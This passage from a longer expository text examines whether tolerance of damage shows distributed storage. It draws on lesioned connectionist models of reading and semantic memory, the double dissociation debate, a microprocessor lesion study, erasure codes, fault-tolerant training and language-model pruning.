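Feldman rejected the single-neuron scheme because it would need more neurons than the brain has. The visual system registers at least six properties at each point, among them orientation, colour, depth and size. If each property can take ten values, a separate neuron for every combination would require a million neurons per point. With a million points, the total is a trillion, about ten times the number in the brain. Overlapping codes need far fewer neurons. If each neuron responds to a narrow range of one property and to half the range of each of the other five, 1,920 neurons per point are enough, because the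 combination of active neurons identifies the values precisely.

This saving has a drawback, which Feldman called cross-talk. If two objects appear together, the active neurons may fit the size of one combined with the orientation of the other just as well as they fit the real objects. The problem gets worse as more neurons take part in each concept, and if every concept were a pattern over the whole network, thinking of two at once would garble both. Spreading a concept over many units also requires more wiring. Connecting *N* units directly to *M* other concepts takes *N* × *M* connections, while connecting them through a single intermediate unit takes only *N* + *M*. Feldman also cited Willshaw's analysis, which implied that a memory of a million units works reliably only if each pattern activates about 20 of them.

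Feldman was equally wary of inferring distributed storage from behaviour. James Anderson and Hinton had said the reading network had distributed representations of non-words such as YEAD. Feldman replied that it only behaves as if it had them, because many word units contribute to the result. It would not, for instance, recognise YEAD as something it had seen before.

Compact codes also undermine the assumption that wider distribution makes failure more gradual. Suppose a concept survives as long as most of its units do, and that damage strikes units at random. The share of concepts that survive then depends on how many units each one has:

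| Units destroyed | 1 unit per concept | 3 units | 21 units | 101 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 17% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Wide distribution protects against moderate damage, but then almost everything fails at about the same point, because each item here either survives completely or is lost. In the rose and steak network, by contrast, each lost unit only weakens the output, and spreading the items over more units would make the decline smoother. Networks that settle on one complete answer, as the word network does, behave more like the designs in the table, where the one with a single unit per concept declines most gradually.

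## Damaged reading and meaning networks with selective losses

The word network of 1986 sometimes replaced a word with another that resembled it in spelling or meaning. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, make the same mistakes. They may read RIVER as "ocean" (a semantic error) or SCANDAL as "sandals" (a visual error). Nearly all patients who make semantic errors also make visual errors. Most explanations attribute this to damage at several points on the route from print to meaning and speech. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice built a larger network and found that a single lesion could produce both kinds of error. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, describe that network and test which features of its design matter.

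### From letters to meanings

The network has 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 middle units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as "brown" or "found on farms". Another 60 units, called clean-up units, receive activity from the meaning units and send activity back. To keep the network small, Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300 in all. They trained it on 40 short words in five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Each word has about 15 features. Words in the same category share more features than words in different ones, but a word's spelling gives no clue to its meaning.

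When the network receives the letters of a word, the middle units first produce a rough version of its meaning. The clean-up units respond to combinations of features and push the meaning units towards a pattern the network has learned. This settles the activity on the word's exact meaning after seven rounds of updating. A stable pattern of this kind is an *attractor*, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*.

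Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections at different stages, or added random noise to the weights, and then tested all 40 words. The damaged network seldom produced an exact meaning, so they needed a rule for deciding which word it had read. They compared its output with every stored meaning by taking the cosine of the angle between the two patterns, which is 1 when the patterns point in the same direction. They counted the closest word as the response if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than any other word's, and otherwise recorded an omission.

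If the network answered "cot" to CAT, that counted as a visual error, because the words share at least one letter. "Dog" was a semantic error, "rat" was mixed because it is similar in both ways, and "mug" was unrelated. If wrong words were picked at random, about 30% would be visual errors, 12% semantic, 6% mixed and 52% unrelated. Lesions almost anywhere produced higher ratios of visual, semantic and mixed errors to unrelated ones than random picking would. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired the network least. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors and damage near the meanings relatively more semantic errors, but the types still occurred together.

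Some mixed errors are coincidences, since a visually similar word may happen to belong to the same category. If *V* errors are purely visual and *S* purely semantic, the expected number of coincidences is *Vs*/(1 − *s*) + *Sv*/(1 − *v*), where *v* = 0.36 is the chance that two different words from the list look alike by the one-letter rule, and *s* = 0.18 is the chance that they share a category. With 30 visual and 20 semantic errors, we would expect about 18 mixed ones. All but one type of lesion produced more mixed errors than this formula predicts, so similarities in spelling and meaning were not acting independently.

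Because the network uses attractors, damage to the part that deals only with meaning can cause a visual error. CAT and COT look alike but mean different things, and it is hard for a network to turn similar inputs into very different outputs in one step. This network can give both words similar rough meanings, provided each falls in the right basin, and the clean-up units then separate them. A lesion among the clean-up connections shifts the boundaries between basins, so the rough meaning of CAT may lead to "cot".

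Two lesions left the network with nearly equal reading scores but very different amounts of knowledge, as its omissions showed. With every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units removed, the network read 40% of the words correctly and gave no response to the rest. In 91.7% of these omissions, its output was still closer to the average meaning of the correct category than to that of any other, compared with 20% expected by chance. With 30% of the connections from the letters to the middle units removed, it read 35.3% of the words correctly, but its output was closest to the correct category in only 48.3% of omissions.

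### What the mixture of errors depends on

Plaut and Shallice varied the arrangement of units and the learning procedure, and replaced the cosine rule with a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds. The mixture of errors persisted as long as working attractors remained between the lesion and the output. Single lesions also produced two-step errors, like a patient's reading of SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". More severe lesions raised the share of unrelated errors.

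Visual and semantic errors can occur together without damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that people with normal reading make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words, and that a network of this type does the same when its input is degraded. The combination is therefore evidence of how a system gets from spelling to meaning, but little evidence of where a lesion is.

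These errors are also limited evidence for distributed storage. Plaut and Shallice list distributed patterns for spelling and meaning among the properties that produce the errors, but the units between those patterns could be localized. Suppose each word had a single middle unit that received activity from the word's letters and meaning features, competed with the other word units and activated its own features. When the network read CAT, weak letter signals would sometimes let COT's unit win, and noise among the features would sometimes favour DOG's. Such a network should also make visual, semantic and mixed errors. Removing the middle units one at a time, as Hinton and Sejnowski did in 1986, would distinguish the two designs.

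After one lesion to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, Hinton and Shallice's network still read 75% of the food words, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. They had not set aside any part of the network for food. No other lesion had this effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Someone who had studied only the first network could easily have concluded that it had a food module.

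### Living and man-made things

Some patients lose most of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of other objects. One patient, JBR, could identify 6% of living things from pictures but 90% of nonliving things. Other patients have the opposite problem, which suggests that the brain has a separate store for each category. Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues proposed instead that people know living things mainly by how they look and man-made things mainly by what they are for. In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) tested whether a network built on this idea would show the same selective losses.

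They first asked 42 students to underline words in dictionary definitions. Half marked descriptions of appearance, and the other half marked descriptions of what the thing does or is for. Definitions of living things contained an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, compared with 1.57 and 1.11 for nonliving things. Both kinds of definition therefore described appearance more than function, but the difference was much larger for living things.

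The network has 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, 60 for visual features and 20 for functional features. Farah and McClelland gave it ten living and ten nonliving things to learn, each a random pattern. In keeping with the students' answers, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing 9.4 and 6.7. The network learned to produce the name from the picture and the picture from the name. They then destroyed random visual or functional units and counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to the other 19:

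| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

The most severe visual damage left the network no better than guessing (5% correct) at linking names and pictures of living things. Averaging over all 20 items would hide the loss of this category, showing only a decline in accuracy from 98% to 39% under visual damage.

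This network represents visual and functional features in separate groups of units, but it has no units reserved for living or nonliving things. The lesions reveal a real division between the two kinds of features, and it would be a mistake to label its sides "living" and "nonliving" just because patients fail on those categories.

Warrington's proposal does not easily explain why patients who have lost their knowledge of living things often do badly on questions unrelated to appearance, such as which animal provides wool. Farah and McClelland's network showed a similar deficit. When they destroyed 99% of the visual units, the match between the functional units' activity and the correct pattern fell to 0.65 of its normal value for living things and 0.81 for nonliving things, although every functional unit was intact. The functional units rely partly on activity from the visual units, and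 for living things they lose most of that input. Cases like this made Farah doubt the locality assumption.

The way the network was trained affected how well it withstood damage. After each pass through the training items, Farah and McClelland shrank every weight by 2%, which tends to keep a network from depending on a few strong connections. The same lesions did much more harm to a version with the same units and training items that learned without this shrinkage. They took the difference as a sign that shrinkage had spread the associations over more connections. If so, the comparison supports the connectionists' inference from graceful degradation to distributed storage, since the networks differed in little else. The selective losses went in the same direction in both networks.

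More damage could improve performance. In another experiment, they cut the connections from names to visual features. With 80% of these connections gone, the network chose the right picture for 66% of the names of nonliving things. With all of them gone, it chose correctly for 80%. The remaining connections had been sending misleading activity to the visual units, which interfered with useful input from the functional units. For living things, where the functional units could contribute little, accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

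### The dispute over double dissociation

Wood's small memory had shown a double dissociation without separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reported one in a much larger reading network, modelled on two patients. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more meaning features than the abstract words. Cutting connections between the letters and the first middle layer harmed abstract words more, while cutting connections to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both routes, but, as *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the extra features let concrete words make better use of the feedback connections, so they depended less on the direct route from the letters.

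John Bullinaria and Nick Chater were more sceptical about such results. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they trained a network with eight inputs, 16 middle units and eight outputs to copy its input, except for 32 of the 256 possible patterns, where it had to reverse the last three digits. Removing one middle unit caused errors on 50% of the exceptions and 0.9% of the regular patterns. Removing a different one caused errors on 50% of the regular patterns and 25% of the exceptions. The network had twice as many middle units as the task required, yet some still had enough influence to act like modules. Bullinaria and Chater doubted that one could identify any function of these units from the deficits.

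This small-network artefact can arise when one unit's contribution is larger than the total input. Suppose an output unit gives the right answer when its total input is positive, and its total of +1 comes from +5 from one middle unit and −4 from another. Losing the first unit reverses the answer. If a hundred units contribute about +0.01 each, losing any one of them makes almost no difference. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 middle units on one task. Many single contributions exceeded the total in the smaller network, but very few did in the larger one. He estimated that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before the artefact disappears.

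By 1995 the two researchers had concluded that in sufficiently large networks only single dissociations remain, with exceptions failing before regular items. Bullinaria traces this to learning. Training a network to read the regular word DINT aloud also improves its reading of TINT, because both words need the same weight changes. Training it on the exception PINT makes its reading of TINT slightly worse. Regular words accumulate consistent weight changes, which move the network's answers further from the point of error, so these words survive more damage. Training on a word more often has the same effect. A network of past-tense verbs that Virginia Marchman built in 1993 apparently contradicted the rule by losing its regular verbs first, but she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often.

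On Bullinaria's account, Plaut's result is not a contradiction either. The two lesion sites contribute in different degrees to the two kinds of word, and damage to each site produces a single dissociation. The only disagreement is whether to call the sites modules, a word whose definitions vary so much that he suggested avoiding it. However, Bullinaria went on to find a counterexample to the 1995 conclusion. He trained a network with one layer of 100 middle units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, presenting the irregular items about 30 times as often. The network then lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage. He obtained a full double dissociation in this distributed network, which had no separate routes, by choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections.

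The result looks contrived because it requires a precise balance between frequency and regularity. But languages may have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often.

### Crossing curves and chance

Two tasks can also appear to dissociate because they draw differently on one resource. The comparison of compact codes showed that concepts spread over 21 units can survive moderate damage better than concepts stored in one unit each, but survive severe damage less well. If a single pool of units stores both kinds, a patient who has lost 40% of the pool and another who has lost 60% would show opposite selective losses, although they differ only in the amount of damage.

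We can detect this artefact by comparing the patients on each task rather than the tasks within each patient. With the artefact, the patient with the smaller lesion does better on both kinds of concept. But CAV read more abstract words than PW, and PW read more concrete words than CAV. A single resource cannot produce such a crossover if extra damage never improves performance. That condition usually seems safe, but in Farah and McClelland's network extra damage improved performance on the names of nonliving things at least once.

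Their main lesions pass the crossover test. The network with 60% of its visual units destroyed did better on nonliving things than the network with 99% of its functional units destroyed (88% against 73%), and worse on living things (70% against 100%). This justifies inferring that the network has more than one resource, but the four scores don't show that those resources are visual and functional features.

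Chance can also mislead researchers who pick out the most striking patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single route and argues that its apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would do more than 20 points better on the first task, and about 23 would do that much better on the second. In the network of concrete and abstract words, too, random damage to either route could produce either deficit. Researchers can lesion a simulated network a thousand times and look at the whole distribution of results, which neurologists can't do with patients.

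Chater concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged individually, alongside other evidence. A single dissociation is sometimes more useful. One patient could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria's single-route reading networks lost irregular words after damage, as some other patients do, but never showed this pattern. The patient's deficit therefore counts against those particular models, whether or not anyone finds a patient with the reverse deficit.

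### The choice of damage

All these comparisons assume that the method of simulating a lesion matters little. Early studies supported this, but Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that it can be wrong. They re-examined a network that links names, descriptions and visual features through one central layer. Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used the network to explain a difference between two groups of patients. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, tend to lose knowledge of all categories, while some survivors of herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, lose mainly knowledge of living things. In the simulations by Lambon Ralph's team, cutting connections produced the general loss seen in dementia, and adding noise to the weights produced the selective loss seen after encephalitis.

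Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of 48 items. Both sets gave animals more features than man-made objects and made members of a category resemble one another, though in the second set birds and mammals were slightly less alike. They damaged each copy repeatedly in four ways and measured which items it had more trouble naming:

| Type of damage | First training set | Second training set |
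|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No clear difference | Man-made objects worse |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, but by less |
| Removing central units | Animals very slightly worse | Man-made objects slightly worse |
| Weakening all weights | Animals worse | Man-made objects worse |

The first set reproduced the original contrast between cutting connections and adding noise. With the second set, cutting connections led to a selective loss of man-made objects, which resembles neither disease. The network's architecture was the same for both sets, so the direction of a selective loss may depend as much on what a network has learned and how the experimenter damages it as on how its parts are organised. In a second model, which produces routine sequences of actions, Guest and colleagues found that every type of damage except weakening all the weights had equivalent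 effects. They attribute the difference between the models to the training items, whose statistics drive naming errors in the first model but play no direct role in the second model's errors.

Error patterns can still rule out explanations that a total score cannot. Random guessing would not produce Hinton and Shallice's mixture of errors, and a single resource would not normally produce a full crossover. Neither result shows whether storage is distributed.

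## Lesions in machines whose design is known

Conclusions drawn from brain lesions are hard to check because nobody knows the brain's organisation independently. Trained networks are easier to inspect, but someone still has to work out what their units do. Anyone can look up the design of a manufactured machine, so if lesion experiments lead to the wrong conclusion about its organisation, they could do the same for a brain.

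### A processor and three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed every transistor and wire, producing a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

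"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. The study then started each video game and counted the game as lost if the system never drew the first frame.

| Games stopped by the lesion | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
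| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers. The 186 transistors in the second row belong to circuits for these operations. Disabling one can stop one game and not another because, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) puts it in retelling the study, one program happens to use an operation that another does not. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, and a neuropsychologist might conclude that the chip has a separate part for each game. Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading".

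Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. But the "Donkey Kong transistor" would become a transistor for two games if the experimenter added a fourth game that also subtracts, and for none if a programmer rewrote Donkey Kong to avoid subtraction, even though the chip hadn't changed. Subtraction is localized on the chip, but comparing whole games won't reveal that. The same problem arose in Farah and McClelland's network, where damage to the visual units looked like damage to a store for living things.

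The other rows of the table also need careful interpretation. A transistor that a game needs only after the first frame would count as harmless. A transistor stuck in the "on" position stops contributing and may also send a wrong signal, so some of the 1,560 apparently vital transistors might have done less harm if they had only stopped sending signals.

The chip does not degrade gracefully. Averaged over the three games, damage to any one of about 1,755 transistors, half the total, makes a given game fail. If lesions did not interact, a game would survive ten random lesions about once in a thousand attempts. This fits the contrast that Rumelhart and McClelland drew in 1986 between networks and computer programs.

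Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could isolate a single operation, perhaps by making the processor repeat one calculation at every step. Coarser damage can also lead to a correct conclusion. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment published three years before the chip study, describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those with display problems all have damaged video cards, and she rightly infers that a computer needs the card to display video. Her method works because the card's job closely matches the ability she tests. Jonas and Kording accepted that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they denied that knowing where a function is amounts to understanding how it works.

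Stanford's commentary on the study, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, noted that the comparison is limited because engineers understand the processor as a hierarchy of modules built from smaller modules, and nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. If it doesn't, the correct description of a brain may look nothing like the one that lesions failed to recover from the chip. But this is no reason to trust lesions more in brains. The study also proposed, more generally, that researchers first try their methods on systems they fully understand, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommended this for research on tinnitus.

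Researchers who ablate parts of language models face similar difficulties. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes five attention heads whose removal had a larger effect than removing random heads or other heads in the same layer. This effect held up on new data, but the evidence that the heads were specific to the task did not. The results also depended heavily on how heads were removed. Zeroing each head's output at the wrong stage of the calculation ranked the heads in an order almost uncorrelated with that from the corrected method (*r* = 0.057), and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five.

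### Lesions in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replied to the chip study by blaming the practice of damaging one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and six possible actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They then removed each neuron and connection, first singly and then in many combinations.

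Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, had little effect on the score. Cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more harm than any other single lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the connections contributing most in the network were those through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other. If the loop normally restrains neuron 0, cutting it would let the neuron disrupt the others, while removing the whole neuron would prevent that disruption. Similarly, in the *Sprague effect* in animals, a second brain lesion partly or completely restores an ability that the first one abolished.

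To combine the results, they calculated each element's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among those who produced it. An element's Shapley value is how much the score falls when that element is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing all the elements one by one. For example, if a machine scores 100 as long as either of two copies of a part works, removing one copy doesn't lower the score, so both copies seem useless when only one is removed at a time. But removing the second copy as well lowers the score by 100. Each copy goes second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

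By this measure neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network. The two methods also gave different results for which neurons held the network back. Performance improved when either neuron 4 or neuron −5 was missing, but in the combined lesions it was neuron −4 that had a markedly negative value. The method is hard to scale because the number of combinations doubles with every added element. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample 1,000 orders of removal even for their small network, and the chip has over six million possible combinations of just two lesions.

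Combined lesions can expose redundancy and interference that single lesions miss, but they would not have corrected the main error in the chip study. No matter how many other transistors the experimenter removed, the results would still link a transistor in the subtraction circuit to Donkey Kong but not to games that don't use subtraction.

### Copies and codes

Data storage is a cleaner test of whether damage tolerance implies distributed storage, because engineers use both localized and distributed designs to survive disk loss.

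Suppose a computer has to store four blocks of data. The simplest way to protect them against disk failure is to use eight disks and put each block on two of them. Storage is completely localized, since each disk holds only one block. Yet the system loses no data if any one disk fails, and the average loss grows smoothly as more disks fail.

An *erasure code* instead turns the four blocks into six pieces, called shards, and puts each on a separate disk. Let each block be a number from 0 to 256, and call the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Shard number *x* is

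*a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³,

keeping only the remainder after division by 257, so that the shards stay as small as the blocks. If the blocks are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the six shards are 10, 37, 96, 199, 101 and 71. Every shard depends on all four blocks and every block contributes to all six shards, so storage is distributed in both of van Gelder's senses, extended and superposed. Engineers call a code like this *non-systematic*, because no shard is a plain copy of a block.

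Each surviving shard supplies one equation. Any four are enough to find the four unknown numbers, in the same way that four points determine a cubic curve, so any two disks can fail without any loss. After a third failure only three equations remain. If shards 1, 2 and 3 survive, they give:

- *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 10
- *a* + 2*b* + 4*c* + 8*d* = 37
- *a* + 3*b* + 9*c* + 27*d* = 96

The original blocks satisfy these equations, but so do 254, 12, 255 and 3. There are 257 solutions, and each block takes every possible value exactly once across them. The surviving disks therefore rule out many combinations of blocks but provide no information about any single block. Losing one more disk takes the system from recalling every block perfectly to recalling none.

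A *systematic* code lies between these two designs. Four of its six shards are plain copies of the blocks, and the other two are mixtures like those above. It too survives any two losses, but after a third some of the plain copies remain readable. The table shows the average share of the blocks that each system can recover after random failures:

| Disks lost | Two copies of each block (8 disks) | Systematic code (6 disks) | Non-systematic code (6 disks) |
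|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 79% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 64% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The most localized of these systems declines most gradually and the most distributed one collapses, so an experimenter who took gradual decline as a sign of distributed storage would rank them in exactly the wrong order.

A connectionist could fairly object that neural networks do not store data as an erasure code does. An erasure code has to recover each number exactly, while a network often needs only the right sign or the closest match and can tolerate a noisy signal. A network's gradual decline therefore depends on how it reads out its memories, not only on the sharing of weights.

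### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn, who led the opposition to connectionism, had already separated robustness from the theory it was supposed to support. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they defended the *classical* view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer. As they describe the argument from damage, connectionists contrast their networks with a conventional computer, which keeps each item at its own address.

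Their reply distinguishes two levels. A theory of cognition describes what a system represents and which operations it performs on those representations, while a theory of implementation describes the physical parts that carry out the operations. They suggested testing which level an argument belongs to by asking whether its claim is true of an ordinary computer at the level of its hardware. They thought resistance to damage was so obviously a matter of implementation that it should hardly come up in debates about cognition. A symbolic machine can spread its memory over physical space, for instance by storing it optically or in registers built from neural networks.

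They added that spreading an item over a model's units does not by itself protect it from a brain injury. If the units stand for abstract quantities, all of them might depend on one small patch of tissue. A system that resists damage to one place may still be vulnerable to other kinds of damage.

The erasure code shows that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about symbolic machines. A computer can store its files with such a code and still run the same programs, with no change in their symbols or rules. One of their examples is less convincing. Computers of the 1960s had "ferrite core" memories, which stored each bit in a small magnetic ring and typically placed the bits of one word on different planes. Without redundancy, spreading a word out like this makes it more vulnerable, because damage to any of the planes can corrupt it. They also conceded that one kind of resistance to damage appears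 incompatible with localization, but they needed to concede this only if they had in mind a system without spare copies.

Graceful degradation can also mean coping with incomplete input. They thought classical programs might do this badly only because the programs were not yet sophisticated enough. They also denied that connectionist models did any better, citing McClelland and Kawamoto's 1986 model of sentence understanding, which "fail[s] quite unnaturally" when information is missing.

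### Whether robustness comes free

Connectionists could accept that a symbolic machine can resist damage, but argue that an engineer has to add copies or codes to make a conventional computer robust, while a network is robust without such additions. If so, robustness in the brain would still favour a network over a symbolic machine, because we would expect a network to be robust, whereas a symbolic machine would be so only by luck. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, reports that connectionists doubted whether a classical system could have all the advantages in question and still keep its symbolic level independent of the hardware.

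Engineers wanted to know whether networks are inherently robust because they hoped to build them into chips with faulty components. According to *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015), some in the field believed that a large enough network would tolerate faults automatically because it broadly resembled a brain. Studies from around 1990 mostly contradicted this. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* (1990) examined a network that recognises characters and concluded that tolerance is "not self-evident" and needs a suitable learning procedure. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* compared two common types of network and found neither inherently tolerant of losing units. Their tolerance differed markedly and also depended on the training method and the random starting weights. Bullinaria and Chater's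 small network, which lost half of the regular patterns when they removed one middle unit, was therefore not an anomaly.

Extra units did not reliably make networks more fault-tolerant. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* cites an experiment by Carter and Segee in which pruning a network barely reduced its tolerance, so the surplus units had apparently provided little protection. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* showed that networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in reliability when the hardware fails. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, because even among networks, the function computed does not determine robustness.

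Spreading information more widely could also protect against one fault and increase the harm from another. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a network in which each input activates several cells of a table and the output is the sum of their weights. Nearby inputs share cells, and the more cells each input activates, the more widely the network generalises. Wider generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum. For example, suppose an output of 1 is the sum of equal weights, and no weight can exceed 1. With four weights, losing one lowers the output by 0.25, and one stuck at its maximum raises it by 0.75. With 20 weights, losing one lowers the output by only 0.05, but one stuck at its maximum raises it by 0.95 and affects more inputs.

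Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found the same asymmetry for units. A unit stuck at the supply voltage can cause a far larger error than one that goes silent. Their remedy was to use many more units and limit how much each can contribute, the kind of special provision that was supposed to be unnecessary in networks.

### Training with unreliable units

A more promising way to make networks robust was to damage them during training. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained networks to pass a message through a layer of unreliable middle units. In one experiment, a network had eight inputs, 30 middle units and eight outputs. One input was active at a time, and the network had to activate the matching output. During training, random middle units misfired, reversing the sign of their activity.

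The pattern of activity in the middle layer is a code for the input. A single misfire can turn one code into another if the two differ on only one unit. If every pair differs on at least 13 units, the correct code remains the closest after any six misfires. Thirty units are enough to keep eight codes well separated, but a training procedure that only corrects wrong outputs can succeed without separating them that well. Judd and Munro found that ordinary *backpropagation*, the standard method of tracing errors back to the weights that caused them, did not space the codes as well as it could have. As they increased the rate of misfiring in training, both the average and the smallest distance between codes grew, until the rate approached one half. Networks trained with more misfiring also gave more correct answers when tested with faults.

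This suggests another explanation for the robustness of the word network of 1986. Hinton and Sejnowski's units switched on and off at random as part of the learning procedure, not to protect against damage, so the network learned with unreliable units, much as Judd and Munro's did. Farah and McClelland's network became more robust when they shrank its weights during training. The connectionist answer may therefore be right about networks that learn under certain conditions, but it is wrong about networks in general. An experimenter who finds that a network is robust may be learning more about how it was trained than about what kind of system it is.

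*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) observed that even where training produced robustness, the methods were rules of thumb tested by experiment and did not guarantee fault tolerance. It derived a guarantee for the case in which faults are very likely to change the weights only slightly, but this does not cover the rare faults that do the most harm.

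Robust training does not always produce more widely shared storage either. In another of Judd and Munro's experiments, a network had to send four messages through six unreliable units, with at most one unit in each group of three misfiring at a time. With a small reliable layer added to decode the result, the network learned the codes 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The messages look distributed because each is a pattern over all six units, but the first three units all carry one binary digit and the last three all carry another. Training with faults had therefore produced three copies of each digit, which the decoder can recover by majority vote.

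## Networks that keep working after heavy pruning

Engineers prune language models to save memory and computing time, and they can often remove much of a model with little visible effect. This looks like graceful degradation on a large scale, but engineers usually try to remove the parts that matter least, and they often retrain the model afterwards.

### How pruning methods choose their targets

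The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. A small weight can still matter if the network's error is very sensitive to it, so Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much removing each weight would raise the error. At the end of training, the error is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and the rise depends mainly on its curvature. Setting a weight *w* to zero raises the error by about ½*hw*², where *h* is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. For example, magnitude pruning would remove a weight of 0.1 with *h* = 100 before a weight of 1 with *h* = 0.2, although removing the first raises the error by about 0.5 and removing the second raises it by only about 0.1.

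According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), researchers later found that magnitude pruning also works well in large networks if they fine-tune the network (train it further) afterwards. Fine-tuning a large language model takes a lot of compute, so newer methods use a small sample of text, called the calibration set, to determine what each part does.

One such method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the activity arriving through it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. This resembles Optimal Brain Damage applied to a single unit. Removing a weight changes the unit's summed input by the weight times the incoming activity, and the total squared change over the sample is the square of Wanda's score. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, so the pruned model differs from the original in more than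 the weights removed.

How much pruning harms a network depends heavily on the method. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, removed half the weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 30% under Wanda and more than a hundredfold under magnitude pruning.

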